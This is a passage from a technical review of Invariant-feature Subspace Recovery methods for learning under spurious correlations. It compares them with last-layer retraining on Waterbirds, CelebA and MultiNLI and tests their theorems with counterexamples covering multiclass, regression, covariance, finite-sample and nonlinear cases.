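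ISR-Cov's theorem seems closer to applying because it needs only two environments, but it assumes exact covariance matrices. Here, one matrix is always estimated from a small group, either the 56 waterbirds on land or the 184 landbirds on water. A covariance matrix estimated from 56 images has a rank of at most 55, far below the full rank of 2,048. Wang and colleagues therefore typically compress the features with principal component analysis first. They also tune d_s, because they don't know its value for these features.

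The code also shrinks the features along the spurious directions, whereas the procedure in the theorems removes those directions. The two are equivalent only if the features shrink to zero, although Wang and colleagues call their modified procedure equivalent. Suppose the code multiplies a spurious feature by 0.1. A linear classifier can undo this by making its weight on that feature ten times larger, so the shrinking would change nothing without a penalty on large weights. But the logistic regression in scikit-learn, the software they used, penalizes squared weights by default, so undoing the shrinking makes the penalty on that weight 100 times larger. How much the final classifier relies on the background therefore depends on the shrinking factor and the strength of the penalty, neither of which appears in the theorems.

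They found that keeping the network's original last layer also worked well in some cases. The shrinking then reduces that layer's weights on the spurious directions, and the algorithm has no final ERM step.

The assumption that invariant and spurious features add up linearly has more support. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted objects onto random backgrounds and compared each composite's feature vector with the sum of the vectors for the object and the background alone. Across 300,000 composites, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.82 for a CLIP network and 0.91 for the newer SigLIP 2. For comparable networks trained on labeled images, it was 0.72 to 0.75. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained on Waterbirds gave a full image a score close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background.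 It is therefore reasonable to try a linear method on such features, but we can't tell from rough additivity how many spurious directions there are.

### Comparison with last-layer retraining

Separate work by Kirichenko and colleagues explains why replacing the last layer helps. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they showed the same network the test birds on a plain gray background, worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

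Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), discards the last layer and fits a new one to data with equal numbers of examples from every group. It doesn't look for a spurious subspace. They fit the new layer ten times on different balanced subsets, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and average the results. The main version fits the layer on held-out validation data. Another version reuses the training data, so it is the closer match to ISR. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

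| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (Wang and colleagues) | 62.9 | 46.4 | 66.0 |
| ERM, then ISR-Cov | 82.5 | 79.7 | 74.2 |
| ERM (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| ERM, then DFR on training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 |
| ERM, then DFR on validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

DFR on validation data scores highest on all three datasets, though only narrowly on MultiNLI. Compared with DFR on training data, ISR-Cov scores much lower on Waterbirds, about the same on CelebA and higher on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds comparison is the least reliable because the two ERM baselines differ by 12 points. ISR-Cov gains 20 points over its own baseline there, while DFR gains 15. So ISR-Cov looks competitive when both methods can fit only the training data, but refitting on a labeled validation set, if one is available, would probably work better. In their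 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge last-layer retraining as related work, but it is not among the methods they combine with ISR.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues looked for the source of DFR's gains by varying the size of the minority groups, from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, in both the training data and the held-out data. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Better balance can't explain ISR's gains on the ERM networks if the code fits the new layer to the pooled, unbalanced data, as the algorithm prescribes. Those gains are better evidence that ISR finds directions that contain information about the background, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

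### How the benchmarks stand today

Researchers still use these datasets. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), ERM's worst-group accuracy is 62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA, within two points of the ISR paper's baselines. Researchers also still use ISR's general strategy of learning a transformation of an ERM network's features, as in *Let Samples Speak* (2025). Hill and colleagues still rank DFR first among last-layer methods, but *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that DFR remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

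A method that scores well on these benchmarks may not do well on other data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 methods across eight benchmarks. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They also checked whether each benchmark ranks methods similarly to other benchmarks whose spurious correlations cause about as much difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA did fairly well on this test, but MultiNLI failed it, so ISR's results on MultiNLI deserve less weight.

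Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the minority groups changed between training and testing. ISR has no protection against this change because it compares backgrounds, not species.

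A harder version of Waterbirds has no minority examples in training, so every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. ISR can't be used here because it needs examples of the same class in both environments, and DFR fails because it needs balanced data. Zaazou and Thomas get 91.8% accuracy on the worst group with a CLIP network by first training it to produce the same features for an object regardless of background. This training requires cut-out images of objects, but no minority examples from the dataset itself.

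All published tests of ISR appear to come from its own authors. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison with DFR on the same frozen features, though it would take very little computation because both methods refit only the last layer.

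## What happens to the guarantees when the assumptions change?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues extended ISR-Mean to problems with more than two classes and to regression, where the target is a number. Both extensions still compare averages across environments, but each changes the data model and therefore what has to stay constant.

### More than two classes

In the Gaussian model, the two classes have mirror-image means. If the spurious mean of class +1 moves by (−1, 1) between two environments, that of class −1 moves by (1, −1), which is along the same line. The second class therefore reveals nothing new. ISR-Multiclass drops this symmetry and lets each class have its own spurious mean in each environment. It has three steps:

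1. For each class, average the inputs in each environment, apply PCA to the E averages, and keep the E − 1 directions with the largest eigenvalues.
2. Collect the directions from all k classes in one matrix, and use its singular value decomposition to find the d_s main directions that they span.
3. Remove those directions and fit a linear classifier to what is left.

Each class can reveal up to E − 1 directions, so k classes can reveal up to k(E − 1). This total must reach d_s, so the method needs ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments (the brackets mean rounding up). With 20 spurious features, it needs 21 environments for mirror-image classes, 11 for two classes without the symmetry, and three for ten classes.

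The theorem's condition on the means is too weak. It requires the spurious means of all classes and environments together to span the spurious space (or as much of it as their number allows). But PCA subtracts the average within each class, so the algorithm uses only the differences between means. Take one class, two spurious features, and three environments with spurious means (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The first two means span the plane, so the condition holds, and three environments are as many as the formula requires. Subtracting the average, (½, ½), leaves (½, −½), (−½, ½) and (0, 0). These lie on one line, so the algorithm can't detect that z_1 + z_2 is spurious. It still keeps E − 1 = 2 directions, and the second is arbitrary because its eigenvalue is zero. If PCA returns z_c as the second direction, the algorithm removes the invariant feature.

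Wang and colleagues write that for k = 1 their condition is equivalent to the affine independence they require for ISR-Mean. The three means above are a counterexample, because three points on a line are not affinely independent.

One-class problems are artificial, but the same thing happens with two classes. In the running example, the means are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for class +1 and (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for class −1. They span the plane, so the theorem guarantees success with ⌈2/2⌉ + 1 = 2 environments. But the means within each class differ only along (1, −1), and according to the same paper, this symmetric case needs d_s + 1 = 3 environments.

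The repair is to require that the within-class differences from all classes together span the spurious space. The algorithm should also keep only directions with positive eigenvalues. This matters when E > d_s + 1, because each class then has at most d_s positive eigenvalues. With both changes, the proof for ISR-Mean carries over. The required number of environments also stays the same, since means in general position meet the stronger condition. In simulations with five spurious features and randomly drawn means, ISR-Multiclass matched the oracle at roughly the predicted number of environments, such as three for three classes.

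The main image test was a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each digit usually has its own color in training and a random color in testing, and the colors serve as environments. ISR-Multiclass raised the average accuracy of an ERM network from 58.2% to 78.5%. The oracle reached 99.0%, so ISR closed about half of the gap. With ten colors and ten classes, ISR can find up to 90 directions, so a shortage of environments probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. The ERM network may not have learned the shapes of the digits well enough for a new linear classifier to recover them.

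### Regression

A continuous target has no classes to average over, so ISR-Regression uses the overall average of each environment. It relies on a different causal model, in which the invariant features come first and determine the target:

z_c ∼ N(μ_c, σ_c²I)

y = w·z_c + b

z_e = W_e z_c + b_e

The matrix W_e and the vector b_e depend on the environment. With x = Az_c + Bz_e as before, the overall average is

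x̄_e = Aμ_c + B(W_e μ_c + b_e).

Only the second term changes between environments. PCA on these averages therefore finds the spurious directions, as in ISR-Mean, and again requires d_s + 1 environments.

This works only if z_c has the same distribution in every environment, which is a strong assumption. Suppose age affects blood pressure in the same way in every hospital, but some hospitals have older patients. ISR-Regression would treat age as spurious because its average differs between hospitals. IRM could still use age, because it requires only that the relationship between age and blood pressure stay the same. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction for classification. IRM assumes that the label's dependence on the features is constant, whereas feature-matching methods assume that the distribution of the features within each class is constant. ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov belong with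 the feature-matching methods.

The test on real data used Law School, a dataset of people who took the bar exam. The task was to predict undergraduate grade averages, with gender defining the two environments. Wang and colleagues resampled the training data so that high grades were more common for one gender, and removed this pattern at test time. Applied to an ERM network, ISR-Regression raised the worst group's R² (the share of the variation in grades that the model explains) from 0.163 to 0.193. An oracle trained on the test set reached 0.299.

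The theorem can't explain this gain, because the resampling violates the model's assumptions. The model assumes that grades depend only on z_c and that z_c has the same distribution for both genders, so average grades should be equal, but the resampling made them unequal. The difference between the two overall averages therefore contains some of the useful signal, and ISR-Regression removes it along with the spurious part. On this dataset the benefit was evidently larger than the loss.

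### When variances do not change together

ISR-Cov needs only two environments because the model gives all spurious features in an environment the same variance. Suppose the two environments of the running example have spurious variances (1, 1) and (2, 1) instead. The difference between the class covariances is then diagonal with entries (0, −1, 0). ISR-Cov therefore detects z_1 as spurious but misses z_2, whose variance is the same in both environments. If the learner keeps both directions with eigenvalue zero, ERM gives z_2 some weight, because z_2 predicts the label in environment 2. Accuracy in the new environment with mean (−1, −1) and variance 1 falls from 84% to about 71%.

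Let D be the difference between the two spurious covariance matrices. The difference between the class covariances is then BDBᵀ, and its zero-eigenvalue directions exclude every spurious feature only if D is invertible, which means the spurious covariance must change in every direction. A third environment with variances (1, 2) would solve the problem if the learner compared it with the second, because both variances differ between those two. Comparing it with the first would identify only z_2 as spurious.

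The opposite failure is worse. Suppose the second environment uses a noisier camera, so the variance of z_c rises from 1 to 4 while both spurious variances rise from 1 to 2. The eigenvalues of the covariance difference are −3 for z_c and −1 for the two spurious directions. ISR-Cov keeps the direction with the smallest absolute eigenvalue, so it discards the invariant feature and keeps a spurious one.

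Strictly speaking, z_c is no longer invariant here, because its best weight falls from 2 to 0.5, and IRM's constraint would exclude it too. But its sign is still the best guess z_c can give in both environments, so a user would want to keep it. ISR-Mean would keep it, given enough environments, because the class means of z_c are unchanged.

ISR-Cov can also use information that other methods don't. Zhou and colleagues show that the invariant subspace can't be identified from any amount of data if environments differ only in a label-dependent shift of the spurious features and that shift is identical everywhere. This is consistent with ISR-Cov, because the variances carry no information in their setting.

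### Iterative feature matching

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of unchanged directions by making part of the spurious covariance random. In each environment, this covariance is an arbitrary matrix plus GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent standard normal variables. An adversary can choose the arbitrary part, within a size limit, but the random part gives a case like (1, 1) and (2, 1) probability zero. The covariance of the invariant features can have any shape but must stay fixed across environments.

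The algorithm in Wang and colleagues' appendix, which they call similar to ISR-Cov, relies on this to remove every spurious direction. It then computes the mean m and covariance S of the projected class 1 data and sets the classifier's weights to S⁺m, where S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S (its inverse on the remaining directions). It never uses class −1, because the model's symmetry already determines that class.

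Their main algorithm, iterative feature matching, divides the environments into small groups and handles one group per round:

1. Find the projection that keeps as many dimensions as possible while making the second-moment matrices of each class (the averages of xxᵀ) equal across the environments in the group.
2. Apply the projection, and repeat with a fresh group until only the known number of invariant dimensions remains.
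3. Fit a linear classifier to the result by ERM.

A counting argument explains why each round removes spurious dimensions. A projection that keeps k spurious dimensions has roughly k·d_s adjustable entries, and each environment imposes roughly k² equations, so the projection can satisfy the equations of only about d_s/k environments by coincidence. A group of a few environments therefore limits the surviving spurious dimensions to a fraction of d_s. If each round halves them, 32 spurious dimensions become 16, 8, 4 and 2, and a last round removes the rest. Doubling d_s adds only one round. Each round needs a separate group of environments so that its randomness is independent of the projections already chosen.

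Chen and colleagues state the total as O(log d_s) environments, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in d_s. But the number of environments per round can also grow with log d_s, so the proved total is closer to the square of the logarithm, which is still far below d_s when d_s is large. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that ERM and IRM "cannot generalize" with too few environments. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2022 version, they wrote more cautiously that these methods "can fail".

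In theory, ISR-Cov needs only two environments, while iterative feature matching needs a logarithmic number. But both methods discard an invariant feature whose variance changes, and neither group tested its method against the other's. In simulations with three invariant and 32 spurious features, iterative feature matching was more accurate than ERM, IRM and CORAL, a method that penalizes differences in feature means and covariances during training. However, Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test environments, which users can't do in practice.

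### Finite data

Every ISR theorem assumes unlimited data from each environment. With n examples from a Gaussian, the standard error of an estimated variance is about √(2/n) times the variance, which is 2% for 5,000 examples and 20% for 50. ISR-Cov can't reliably detect changes smaller than this error. Detecting changes is harder in high dimensions. If 2,048 independent features all have variance 1, the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from 8,192 examples will range from about 0.25 to 2.25.

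Estimation error also changes what can be guaranteed. Suppose sampling noise leads the learner to use the score z_c + 0.05z_1 instead of z_c. In an environment where the mean of z_1 is −20, the two terms cancel on average and accuracy falls to 50%. The invariant predictor has the same error rate in every environment only because its weight on the spurious features is exactly zero. With finite data, a guarantee would have to assume a limit on how far a new environment can be from the training ones.

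Standard perturbation theory suggests that the error in the estimated subspace should be at most proportional to the error in the estimated matrix divided by the true matrix's smallest nonzero eigenvalue. No published version of ISR includes this analysis. Zhou and colleagues report sharp transitions in the amount of data needed to recover an invariant subspace, but their identifiability criterion concerns whether an invariance objective has a unique solution, not whether a particular algorithm finds it.

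Two papers from September 2026 that cite ISR address sample size directly, but for general classifiers rather than subspace recovery. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how many examples N each environment must supply for ERM to come within ε of the best classifier for each environment. The stated criterion is

N ≥ χ/(2ε²E) + κd_vc/(εm).

Here χ depends on the desired confidence, d_vc measures the complexity of the set of classifiers, m measures how clearly the labels are separated, and κ is a slowly growing factor. With the paper's illustrative values and ε = 0.1, each environment needs about 511 examples if there are two environments, 142 if there are ten, and at least 50 however many there are.

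The proof does not establish this, because one step has an inequality backwards. A single classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training loss at least as high as that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment, but the proof assumes it is no higher. For example, suppose two environments have the same inputs, but every label is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Separate classifiers make no errors, while any single classifier has an average error of 50%, however large N is.

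The companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), studies training with a penalty on complex models. Its bounds depend on stability, β, which is the most that a model's average loss can change when one environment's data is replaced. In the first theorem, the probability that the average loss exceeds its expected value by ε is at most exp(−2ENε²/β²).

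This bound is also wrong. Suppose there are four environments with one example each, and each loss is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing one example changes the average by at most ¼, so β = ¼. The average is at least ¼ above its expected value of ½ when at least three of the four losses are 1, which has probability 5/16, or about 31%. The theorem's upper bound on this probability is e⁻⁸, about 0.03%. The error comes from rescaling ε by EN without justification, and the paper's later bounds for penalized training rely on the same theorem.

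Both papers also include a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, which the learner can't reduce. ISR's theorems have no such term, because under their assumptions the classifier doesn't depend on anything that changes. So even if their proofs were correct, the two papers wouldn't establish how much data ISR needs to find the right subspace.

### Nonlinear mixing

The proofs also assume that x is a linear function of the hidden features. Suppose there is one invariant feature z_c and one spurious feature z_e, and the learner observes x₁ = z_c + z_e² and x₂ = z_e. Let μ_c = 1, let all variances be 1, and let the spurious mean be 1 in one training environment and −1 in the other. The average of z_e² is 1 + 1 = 2 in both environments, so the class averages are (3, 1) and (3, −1). These differ only in x₂, so ISR-Mean removes x₂ and keeps x₁, which still contains z_e².

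In a new environment with spurious mean 3, the average of x₁ is 11 for class +1 and 9 for class −1, compared with 3 and 1 in training. A classifier with its threshold near 2 labels most examples +1 and is right only slightly more than half the time. More environments would not help, because no linear combination of x₁ and x₂ equals z_c. The nonlinear function x₁ − x₂² equals z_c, but ISR cannot find it.

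Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ISR can't be applied directly to complex nonlinear data, so they run it on the features of a trained network. This assumes that the network has already made the invariant and spurious features linearly separable, and no theorem shows that ordinary training does this. IRM also has a problem in the nonlinear case, since a nonlinear featurizer can satisfy the IRM penalty on the training data and still fail elsewhere.

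Chen and colleagues also leave nonlinear mixing as an open question, although they argue that feature matching extends to general models. Their evidence comes from Noised MNIST, in which an extra row of noise pixels predicts the digit in training but not in testing. They note that the matching stage of their algorithm would fail to extract useful features there, so they tested variants of CORAL instead. With a three-layer network, ERM scored 56.0%, CORAL on the last layer 65.2%, and CORAL on all layers 77.9%. This supports matching features in several stages, but they again chose the settings by test accuracy. The experiment does not extend the logarithmic guarantee to neural networks.

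### Features that only some environments share

Even when ISR finds exactly the invariant features, other features may be worth using too. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that requiring invariance across more environments can only shrink the set of features that qualify. A model may then lose information that is reliable in most environments but not all.

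This applies directly to ISR-Mean, because each new environment can add directions to the removed subspace but never takes any away. If ten hospitals use the same blood test and the machine in one of them reads 5 units too high, the class averages differ along the direction of the blood test, so ISR-Mean removes it for all ten. In the theory, an additional environment can only help, because the theory assumes that the invariant features stay invariant in every environment anyone might add. A user could choose a smaller d_s to remove fewer directions. The blood test's eigenvalue is 2.25 here if it varies independently of the other features, and ISR-Mean would keep the test only if the truly spurious directions had larger eigenvalues.
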